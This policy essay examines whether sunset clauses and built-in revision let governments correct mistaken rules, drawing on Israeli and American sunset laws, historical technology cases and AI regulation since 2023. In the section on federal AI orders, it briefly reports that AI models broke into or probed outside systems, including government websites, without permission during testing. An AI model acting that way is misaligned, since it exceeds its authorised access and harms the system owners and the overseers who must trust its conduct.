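Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, an Israeli law professor, looked beyond security laws and used several methods to study temporary legislation in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of all laws passed in the first Knesset to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports "a significant gap" between scholars' theories and what the legislature did. He found that the practice did not support the link scholars often draw between temporary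 laws and experiments from which governments learn. A sunset clause forces a decision on a certain date, but somebody still has to collect the evidence for it. The study covers only one country, but it examines legislation in general, so it is better evidence than the individual cases.

### Whether bad laws disappear

Most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov studied in Israel had expired, although scholars commonly assume that legislatures nearly always renew such laws. Sunset clauses can therefore end laws in practice. The laws that ended weren't necessarily bad, because a law written for a temporary problem ought to expire when the problem is over.

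The Israeli survey gives a reason to doubt that people judge an expiring law on its results. Motsenok and colleagues told some respondents that the interrogation policy was new and others that it had already been in force for between six months and five years. Of those told it was in force, 75 percent approved of it, compared with 59 percent of those told it was new. No one was told whether it worked, and six months in force raised approval as much as five years did. Some respondents may have assumed that the government would propose extending a policy only if it had worked. Even so, an existing law seems to have an advantage unrelated to evidence, which partly offsets the burden of winning a renewal vote.

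Colorado passed one of the first American sunset laws in 1976, and 36 states had some form of sunset review by 1982. Most of these laws set dates on which government agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Twelve states later gave up the reviews. According to a survey cited by Underhill and Ayres, the reasons included the money and time they took, heavy lobbying, fewer closures than expected, and little public interest.

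*An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It uses data on American states from 1963 to 2022, according to *New Research*, a summary from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works. The paper uses two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in incomes after a state adopts a sunset law with the change over the same years in states without one. Synthetic control compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states whose economies had followed a similar path beforehand. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that real output per person was about 27 percent, or roughly 9,000 dollars, higher within ten years of adoption.

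A gain of 27 percent over ten years is too large to believe as the effect of reviewing agencies. It means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, in a country where output per person has usually grown by about 2 percent a year, so sunset laws would have had to more than double the growth rate. More likely, the estimate reflects something else that was happening in the adopting states. Most of them passed their laws between 1976 and 1982, when oil prices changed greatly. Alaska, which the Mercatus Center lists among the states with the most comprehensive type of sunset law, began sending oil through its pipeline in 1977. Unless the method fully separates such a boom from the sunset law, the law's estimated effect will include growth caused by oil.

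Quandt also notes that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" when the comparison leaves out states without a good match, which suggests that a few states produce the largest estimates. Some groups of adopting states show small or negative effects, and the gains tend to taper off after about five years. Only four states put expiry dates on regulations rather than agencies, though these are the closer comparison for AI rules. Tennessee stands out among the four, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person. The replication files for *An Iridescent Sunset* have been public since April 2026, so other economists can check how much the results depend on particular states.

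Even a correct estimate would not show that the states removed the right agencies or rules. Output can rise when a state drops a useless licensing requirement, but it can also rise for a while when the state drops a rule that guards against a rare disaster. The Maine Wire (2022), an outlet that supports sunset laws, cites a 2016 study of all 50 states that found sunset provisions to be the most important policy for reducing the amount of state regulation. This evidence has the same weakness, because less regulation is an improvement only if the states removed worse rules than they kept.

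The federal ban on certain assault weapons shows how hard it is to tell whether an expiry removed a bad law or a good one. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit and told the attorney general to study its effect on violent crime. It let the ban lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. People can disagree about whether the lapse corrected a mistake or ended a good law, depending on whether they think the ban saved lives. None of these studies compared how often good and bad laws survived their renewal dates, so the claim that sunset clauses remove bad laws in particular remains unproven.

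### Terms, tests and reviewers

Texas has the most developed system for reviewing expiring laws. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how a permanent commission reviews the state's agencies on a rotating schedule. Each agency first assesses itself. The commission's staff then analyze its performance, cost and necessity, and the commission holds public hearings before recommending that the legislature keep, reform or abolish the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in the 2024–2025 cycle, few enough to study each one properly.

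President Trump's executive order of April 2025 on energy regulations has less protection against hurried reviews. *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (Jones Day, 2025) explains that the order told agencies to make all the existing rules it covered expire one year after the sunset rule took effect. New rules would last at most five years. An agency can extend a rule repeatedly, by up to five years each time, after inviting public comments on its costs and benefits. But agencies would have to judge their own rules, and many rules would expire at the same time unless extended, so an agency that ran out of time would lose good rules along with bad ones.

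Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, would have inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, compare a rule's actual costs and benefits with the agency's predictions. They would do this only for rules with large economic effects, and the government would try the idea in a pilot study first. Quandt also recommends spending money to measure costs and results, staggering reviews, and banning automatic extensions. This advice is sensible, but it rests on an interpretation of differences between states, and nobody has tested each feature separately.

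The test a law must pass to be renewed can determine in advance whether it expires. Suppose that without a certain safety rule there would be a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year. Even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a 90 percent chance of five years without a disaster. Someone who initially thought the rule was equally likely to prevent all such disasters or to do nothing should be only about 53 percent confident that it works after five years without one. A conditional sunset that required proof of effectiveness would therefore end the rule whether or not it worked. For an AI reporting rule, lawmakers could ask questions that can be answered within a few years, such as whether companies filed accurate reports, whether officials learned of dangers they hadn't known about, and how much compliance cost.

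The length of the term involves a similar trade-off. If the expiry date is far away, Gersen expects interest groups to treat the law as permanent. If it is close, opponents can wait for the law to expire, and the legislature soon has to repeat the work of passing it. Public opinion is a poor guide to the right length. In the third Israeli experiment, 32.5 percent of respondents chose a one-year term when that was the shortest on offer, but only 12.6 percent did when they could choose six months. People seem to pick the shortest option, so their answers depend heavily on which options they are given.

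A five-year term, like the one in Underhill and Ayres's experiment, would span several generations of AI models. A term of one or two years would follow the technology more closely, but it would leave little time to gather evidence and give lobbyists more frequent chances to influence the law. Lawmakers could give the law a longer term and require a yearly review of its technical definitions. If an agency missed a review, an outdated definition would remain in place for a time, but the law would not lapse.

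## Rules for earlier technologies that were corrected or stuck

Statistics on repeal and renewal show when a law ended but rarely whether it should have. Case histories can help with that judgment, because debates, memoirs and official reports often record what people feared, what they later learned, and whether they changed the rule as a result. Three of the cases below are restrictions on gene splicing, motor vehicles and nuclear power. The other two are temporary bans on taxing or regulating a new industry, and Congress has not ended either.

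### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. They did much of this work with E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them feared creating a germ that could start an epidemic or resist antibiotics. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that several molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments in 1973. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety principles in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned those principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

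The NIH guidelines set four levels of containment, the strictest of which required airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, such as releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and required scientists to get NIH's approval for any change to an ongoing project. The guidelines were not law, but scientists complied partly because they could otherwise lose their funding, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that most companies chose to comply as well.

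The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that E. coli K-12, the laboratory strain, could cause an epidemic. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had set no procedure for making them, and the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

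An advisory committee began rewriting the text in January 1977 and delivered a new version in September. Approval took another 16 months and involved two rounds of public hearings, 170 letters, meetings with environmentalists and drug companies, and a review by the government department that oversaw NIH. The new guidelines took effect in January 1979. Fredrickson explains that NIH had avoided a regulatory agency's formal procedures because it wanted to be able to change the rules quickly. The plan backfired, because opponents of the research could object to how NIH was changing the rules as well as to the changes themselves.

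Opponents also tried to stop the government from collecting evidence. One of two lawsuits filed in May 1977 sought to block a study to measure the risk, and a federal court refused to block it in March 1978. If the suit had succeeded, NIH would have had less evidence when it decided which precautions to drop.

The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and lowered the containment level for others. They also included a procedure for further changes, including abolishing the guidelines once they were no longer needed. According to the National Library of Medicine, NIH eased the rules for E. coli after experiments with it had caused no harm. The lack of harm is weak evidence of safety on its own, because the experiments had taken place under strict containment. The specialists' knowledge of the laboratory strain was better evidence, because it didn't depend on whether the containment had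 worked.

Congress could have made the correction much harder by writing the 1976 containment levels into a statute, because NIH could not then have relaxed them without a new law. Members introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. NIH had helped to draft the first, a modest and temporary measure meant mainly to override local rules, but more ambitious proposals soon replaced it. Scientists campaigned against these, and legislators lost interest during 1977 and 1978.

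Fredrickson is not a neutral witness, because NIH paid for most of the research it was regulating. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest at the time. But the later record supports the decision to relax the rules, because three decades of research produced no new epidemic germ by accident.

### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotive Acts regulated heavy steam engines that hauled loads and moved between farms by road. People feared they would frighten horses, block narrow lanes, and break up roads and bridges that local taxpayers had to repair. An act of 1861 let the engines travel at up to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. In 1865 Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 it dropped the flag and shortened the distance to 20 yards,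 but also let counties restrict the engines' hours and charge for licences.

These rules were not obviously foolish for engines that could weigh 14 tons, but they became so when French and German engineers developed light motor vehicles in the 1880s and early 1890s. Lord Harris, introducing a reform bill in the House of Lords in April 1896, said the worst obstacle was the definition of a locomotive. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the courts had applied it to any vehicle not propelled by a horse or a man's legs. A person could not legally ride a motorised tricycle without three attendants, one walking ahead.

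For cars, the delay in correcting this law was closer to a decade than to the 31 years people often cite, because there was little to correct before light vehicles existed. Once ministers wanted a change, it came quickly. The new act became law in August 1896, less than four months after Harris's speech. The previous government had introduced a similar bill, and its successor took up the idea after the 1895 election despite the change of party.

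The evidence came from abroad. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, said that England was far behind France and that foreigners held the main patents. A.J. Mundella, a former minister, had seen the new cars running in France without accidents. Mundella's observation was only an anecdote, but MPs could at least compare Britain with countries that had not adopted its law, which would have been impossible if every country had restricted cars in the same way.

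Many of the objections in the Commons debate, recorded in Hansard, concerned costs to other people. County representatives worried about their roads and bridges, and Irish members about horse breeding. One MP said a car cost £250, would break down within a fortnight and could do £500 of damage to a wet road. Ministers admitted they were guessing at the details. Harris told the Lords that his department had drafted the bill "in the dark", because Britain had no experience of such vehicles. The bill at first covered vehicles of up to two tons, the Lords raised the limit to four, and the final act covered vehicles under three tons.

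Several members of Parliament wanted speed and wheel width left to regulations, so that officials could adjust them as the invention developed. As a compromise, Parliament replaced the earlier rigid rule with a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour and let a government board set a lower limit without a new act. The board chose 12, and Parliament raised the limit in 1903.

The 1865 act may have been temporary. Hansard lists it in debates on expiring laws in 1897, 1902 and 1912, which suggests that Parliament had to keep renewing it. If so, the renewals did not lead anyone to fix the definition, which was fixed only after people who wanted to build and drive cars had pressed two governments.

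### Nuclear licensing

American reactor regulation began with fears of a serious accident and of radiation reaching the public. Utilities needed a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it, so a company could spend billions of dollars before it knew whether it could sell any power. During the 1970s regulators issued many new requirements while plants were under construction, and builders had to redo finished work. In March 1979 part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, required more safety changes.

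Construction costs rose steeply in these years, and researchers still disagree about how much of the rise regulation caused. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less in many of the other countries and fell in some periods, so nuclear power does not have to become more expensive as countries build more of it. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, because countries also differ in how far they standardise designs and in who builds the plants.

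In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of building American nuclear plants. "Soft" factors such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. But rules may also cause soft costs, for instance when engineers and supervisors wait for an inspector or repeat a job. Orders for new reactors had also collapsed before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive. Winter and Bullock's estimate of deaths from lost nuclear power therefore depends on how much of that loss regulation caused, which nobody has settled.

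The commission corrected the two-stage process in 1989 by creating a combined licence to build and run a plant, and Congress endorsed the idea in 1992. The Vogtle plant in Georgia received the first such licences in 2012. Its two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a total cost of more than 30 billion dollars, over twice the original estimate. Either the old licensing process had not been the main problem, or the industry had lost the skills to benefit from the correction by the time it came. Repealing a rule may not restore the suppliers and trained workers that disappeared while it was in force.

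Radiation limits have been harder to revise because the evidence is difficult to obtain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no completely safe level. At very low doses, any extra cancers would be too few for most studies to distinguish from the many that occur anyway. In 2015 the commission received three petitions to abandon the assumption, and it did not reject them until 2021.

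Recent reforms have come mainly from Congress and the president. A 2019 law required the commission to write rules for new types of reactor by the end of 2027. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, required it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went much further, ordering an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, a wholesale revision of the commission's rules and a reconsideration of the radiation assumption. The following month he dismissed one of the commission's Democratic members.

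The 2019 and 2024 laws had bipartisan support and followed decades of complaints about slow licensing, so they look more like selective correction than the order does. Under the order, as under Trump's order on expiring energy regulations, officials working against a deadline may drop good rules along with bad ones.

### A three-year ban on internet taxes

In 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act because legislators feared that taxes from thousands of state and local governments would hold back the young internet. The act barred new taxes on internet access for three years, though thirteen states that already taxed access could continue. It also barred taxes that treated online sales worse than sales in shops, or that let several states tax the same sale without a credit. The act set up an advisory commission on electronic commerce, so it looked like a pause for study.

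The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* lists eight extensions before Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016, more than 17 years after it began. The ban lapsed in November 2003, and Congress revived it the following year. The last five extensions came within about 15 months, mostly in spending bills, and one lasted 11 days.

The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to update what the ban covered, as advocates of sunset clauses hope. Some states had argued that DSL, an early form of broadband, was a telephone service and therefore taxable. In 2004 Congress brought DSL under the ban, let states tax phone calls made over the internet, and asked its auditors to study the effects on tax revenue and broadband. In 2007 it also removed the exemption from any state that had repealed its old tax, so a state that tried repeal could not reinstate the tax.

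By 2016 the internet no longer needed protection as an infant industry. The case for a tax exemption was now that cheaper access brings more people online, which benefits everyone there by giving them more people to trade and communicate with. But only about 6 percent of the people who stayed offline gave the cost of access as their reason, and most of the exemption's benefit went to households that would have paid for the internet anyway. One estimate put the lost revenue at up to $6.5 billion a year, generously assuming that every state and local government would have charged its full sales tax.

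Even if the ban was good policy, the way it became permanent is less reassuring. *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes* (The Tax Adviser, 2016) reports that Congress passed it as part of a much larger trade bill. Senator Dick Durbin opposed the ban and held up the vote. He relented when the Senate's majority leader promised a separate vote on another internet tax proposal, according to *Internet to Remain Free from Taxation* (24/7 Wall St., 2016). The deal did not depend on any finding about what the ban had achieved. Congress also gave the seven states that still taxed access, which together collected $563 million a year, an exemption only until June 2020.

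### The spaceflight learning period

In 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. Supporters feared that early rules would freeze designs before companies had learned which ones were safe. The ban, called the learning period, was due to last eight years. Companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle. The FAA can still regulate to protect people on the ground, and it can write a rule to protect those aboard after a serious injury or a dangerous near miss.

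The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) and its 2024 version together show seven changes to the expiry date.

| New expiry date | How Congress set it |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The original law of 2004 |
| October 2015 | An aviation law of 2012 |
| October 2023 | A commercial space law of 2015 |
| January, March and May 2024 | Three short extensions |
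| January 2025 | A further extension in 2024 |
| January 2028 | The annual defence bill, December 2024 |

If the ban ends on its current date, it will have lasted 23 years instead of the planned eight. Safety rules will probably arrive later still. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years from the start of its consultations to publish a final rule, and it can't formally propose one until the ban ends.

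The only fatal accident so far was in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The crash met the conditions for an exception to the ban, but the FAA issued no new regulation, and the accident investigators had not recommended any. Not regulating may have been sensible if the fault was specific to one vehicle.

Twenty years of commercial flights have produced little evidence about safety. By May 2025 companies had flown 51 missions. One of the 36 suborbital flights, which reach space without circling the Earth, had ended in disaster, a rate of 2.8 percent. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be from below 0.1 percent to about 14 percent. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to the space station to show an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270, or about 0.4 percent.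 The commercial record is too short to show whether suborbital flights would meet that standard.

The ban was also supposed to give companies time to agree on voluntary standards. In 2023 the RAND Corporation assessed the industry's readiness at Congress's request and did not find that the ban had helped such standards develop. The FAA suggested that progress might have been slow partly because companies had less direction and motivation without rules. Both RAND and the FAA thought the ban should end. The companies' representatives on an FAA advisory committee unanimously disagreed, and the committee said the industry would be ready only when flights were routine, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could block technologies that would make flights safer.

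Nobody can settle this argument from the record, because Congress never said what result would end the learning period. In 2017 the FAA listed signs of readiness, such as how many companies were operating and whether they shared safety data. But it set no targets, and RAND judged the measures too vague for a scientifically valid assessment. Winter and Bullock's proposal to regulate AI when the need becomes clear has the same gap. Without an agreed test, each side can cite the same flights for its own position, and the industry's supporters need only win another extension.

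### Who could revise, and on what evidence

| Case | Legal form | Who could change it | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Conditions on funding | NIH, with its parent department | Laboratory work and expert advice | Relaxed after two and a half years |
| Locomotive Acts | Statute | Parliament | Cars in use abroad | Relaxed about a decade after light cars appeared |
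| Nuclear licensing | Agency rules under a statute | The commission or Congress | Accidents, costs and disputed radiation studies | Partly corrected over decades |
| Internet taxes | Temporary statute | Congress | Data on internet use and tax revenue | Made permanent after 17 years |
| Spaceflight | Temporary statute | Congress | A short flight record with one fatal crash | Still in force |

The legal form of a rule only partly explains how quickly it was corrected. The gene-splicing guidelines were formally the easiest to change and were among the quickest to be corrected. But nuclear regulators could also revise their own rules without a new statute, and they took far longer. Britain needed an act of Parliament to lift its early restrictions on cars, yet the bill passed within months of being introduced.

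It mattered more whether the people who could change a rule had a reason to do so. NIH was responsible for both safety and scientific progress, and the scientists it funded complained constantly about delays. The nuclear commission was responsible mainly for safety. The public would blame it for an accident at a plant it had approved, but hardly anyone would blame it for pollution from a coal plant that ran because a reactor was never built. An official in that position has good reason to keep a doubtful rule. The opposite danger arises when an agency also has to promote the industry, as the FAA does for commercial spaceflight. Congress removed the FAA's similar duty to promote airlines in 1996, after a high-profile crash.

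Congress had the power to revise both temporary bans but did not bear the burdens they created. The internet tax ban took revenue from states and cities, and the spaceflight ban leaves the physical risk with passengers and crew. The companies that benefited had strong reasons to track each expiry date. Congress could also attach an extension to a bill it had to pass anyway, so opponents had to defeat the whole bill or bargain for something else.

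The persistence of these two bans supports Winter and Bullock's warning that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would probably never be reversed. No expiry date ended either ban, which matters for proposals to bar states from regulating AI for a fixed number of years.

The cases are more encouraging about learning without a disaster. NIH relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines after specialists examined the danger, and Parliament relaxed its restrictions on cars after watching other countries use them. In both cases, people could investigate the main danger without causing the harm. Nuclear regulators learned a great deal from Three Mile Island, but the effects of low-dose radiation remain hard to study even with ample funding. In commercial spaceflight, even a fatal crash left the main question open. AI rules about dangerous abilities that researchers can test before release are the most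 likely to be corrected as the gene-splicing guidelines were. Rules against harms that nobody can safely produce or reliably measure may resemble the radiation limits, where no result would persuade either side.

Factors other than evidence mattered in every case. The gene-splicing rules changed because impatient scientists wanted them to, and the British law changed because would-be car makers did. In both cases, the group with the most to gain happened to be right about the risk, but it would probably have pushed just as hard if it had been wrong.

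### Cases chosen for their endings

People who cite these histories usually do so to support a conclusion they already hold. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the red flag law to argue against rushing to regulate AI. It claims the law made people less safe after its repeal because they had never learned how fast vehicles could go, but it gives no accident figures. It also omits that the earlier British act had allowed 10 miles an hour and that Parliament wrote both acts for heavy steam engines. These facts might support a narrower lesson, that legal definitions can accidentally cover later inventions.

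Even a full account of the gene-splicing case can be used to argue for or against precaution. A supporter can say that scientists began with strict rules, learned more and relaxed them within three years, and that nobody came to harm. An opponent can quote Fredrickson's complaint that the overreaction "gravely obstructed" what followed. Neither can say what would have happened without the guidelines. Research might have advanced faster with no ill effects, or a public scare might have led Congress to pass one of the twelve bills.

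Striking examples also don't show how common such cases are. If only one technology rule in 20 became stuck, a writer choosing from 200 rules would still find ten examples of bad laws that stayed in force. Rules that worked, or that officials quietly fixed after a year, rarely become famous. Five cases can show some ways a correction succeeds or fails, but they can't establish how often good and bad rules survive, and the value of revocability depends on those rates.

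The choice of restrictions also biases the comparison. All three are usually criticized as too strict, so correcting them mostly meant loosening them. Asbestos and leaded petrol would suggest a different lesson, because companies sold both for decades after doctors had warned of the danger, and the later bans could not undo the illnesses people already had.

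## AI rules revised, delayed and withdrawn since 2023

Recent AI laws contain many provisions for their own revision, but governments have made most of the large changes since 2023 without using those provisions. President Trump revoked or dropped several of Biden's measures soon after taking office. Colorado and the European Union each passed a new law to change an earlier one whose main duties had not yet taken effect.

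### Built-in revision

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most elaborate arrangements for revision. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and much of the rest every four years. It can also change some parts itself through delegated acts, rules it makes under powers granted by a statute. These powers cover the list of high-risk uses and the computing power threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk".

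The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, keep some control over the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. Under the terms restated in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, either body can block a delegated act within three months or revoke the Commission's power at any time. The powers last five years but, unlike a law with a sunset clause, they renew automatically unless one of the two bodies objects. Revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force.

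*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) scored eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for adaptability. The criteria cover how regulators gather evidence, what prompts a revision, who can start one and what it can change. About three quarters of the laws require some collection of data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act provides for real-time monitoring, and only of very large online platforms. Two laws require companies to report in machine-readable form. Six leave reviews partly to discretion, with phrases such as "where appropriate". In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel argues that the resulting system can detect problems but can't respond to them.

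Schrepel's study scores the text of the laws, so it can't show whether laws with better scores get better revisions. Article 7(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and overall protection does not fall, so Schrepel's criticism that the Commission can only add uses is mistaken.

Delegated acts can't repair a mistake in a law's basic design. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems by their purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose, because the same model could write a poem or help assess a job application. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, which was fairly easy only because the Act had not yet passed. Britain's Parliament found it harder to change its definition of a locomotive, which was already law when light cars appeared.

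### Thresholds that date

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold, apart from inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a model trained as cheaply as DeepSeek's.

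A threshold based on computing power alone also becomes outdated quickly. Suppose a law covers only models that use at least as much computing power as today's best. Suppose also that the computing power used by the best models quadruples each year, while better methods cut the amount needed for a given ability to a third each year. Both rates are roughly in line with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. After two years, the best models would use 16 times the threshold, and the law would cover many models that are no longer remarkable. It would also miss some models as capable as those it was written for, because developers could build them with a ninth of the threshold computing power.

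| Measure | Main threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | An agency for computing power, from 2027; the legislature for cost |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The legislature, after annual recommendations from a state department |
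| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

California's SB 53 is a compromise between a fixed definition and one that officials control. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act changed its threshold from $100 million in training costs to $500 million in yearly revenue before taking effect. A large company can't escape a revenue threshold by finding a cheaper way to train models. But a well-funded laboratory could build a very capable model before selling anything, and would be exempt from the strictest duties when they mattered most.

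### Federal orders and rules

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required developers to report on models above the computing threshold and directed the Commerce Department to keep the definition up to date. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation order listed dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no reason specific to AI. Trump did not order a review that might have justified the revocation until three days later, when he directed officials to examine what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

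Commerce had proposed its quarterly reporting rule in September 2024. Developers would have reported on their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft, but the government dropped the rule along with the order.

Some of the order's contents survived under other names. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on how federal agencies should use AI, but it kept chief AI officers and required agencies to test and assess "high-impact" systems. This was closer to selective repeal than the revocation of the order was, because officials reviewed the guidance and kept parts of it.

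The AI chip diffusion rule was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It let companies export advanced chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and kept the tightest limits on countries such as China. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply and while the public comment period was still open, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries subject to caps. They were predicting these effects, because the main requirements had not yet applied to anyone.

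Whether the mistake was withdrawing the rule or would have been keeping it, the harm could not have been fully repaired later. If the rule would have kept dangerous computing power out of the wrong hands, reinstating it won't bring back chips that companies have since exported. If it would have driven friendly countries to Chinese suppliers, a later repeal might not have won them back.

The fastest reversal took 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. The order could work only because the models were not downloadable.

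The government corrected the mistaken order after only nineteen days, but that speed alone doesn't show that it learned anything. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a correction like this results from testing or negotiation.

By 2026 the administration was also again collecting the kind of information it had stopped seeking in 2025. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. In September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", but on September 29 he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams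 and independent outside auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The accord followed a series of disclosures that AI models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission during testing. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites. Nobody knows whether quarterly reports would have revealed such behaviour sooner. But the government asked for early access to models after 17 months without a reporting rule, so it probably had not decided it could do without information. The 2025 reversal looks like the repeal of a cheap and useful measure. Its replacement is voluntary, so companies can leave it more easily than they could have escaped a final rule.

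### Colorado's two laws

Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or similar opportunities, and required companies to take steps against discrimination by those systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. In a letter quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*, he called it a "complex compliance regime" and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect in 2026.

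Colorado officials had trouble agreeing on how to change the state's AI law. In May 2025, with hours left in the legislative session, Governor Jared Polis, the attorney general and several members of Congress wrote that the work needed more time, Kiowa County Press (2025) reported. The legislature adjourned without changing the law. Polis called it back in August, mainly to deal with federal funding cuts. Technology companies, industry groups and venture capitalists argued that the law would raise costs and hinder innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025). Lawmakers again failed to agree on the substance, so they moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) explains. In a statement reported by GovTech, opponents said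 the delay left residents unprotected and rewarded "intransigence" in the negotiations.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the order cited Colorado's as an example of the laws he objected to. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing its law on April 27, 2026.

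Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in two weeks, after two years of failed negotiation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced the new bill on May 1 and passed it 34–1. The House passed it 57–6, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. The three main sponsors of the 2024 law all put their names to the new one, so the replacement was not the work of opponents who had since taken power. But the sponsors were bargaining over a law that a court had already blocked, so their support doesn't prove that they had come to think it was wrong.

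Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new law as a move from a broad governance framework to notices, records and human review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. People can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

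The new law is easier to adjust than the old one was. The attorney general can clarify by rule what "materially influence" means, after a public hearing, without waiting for the legislature. Under a sunset clause, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, but only until 2030. The law will then become stricter if the legislature does nothing.

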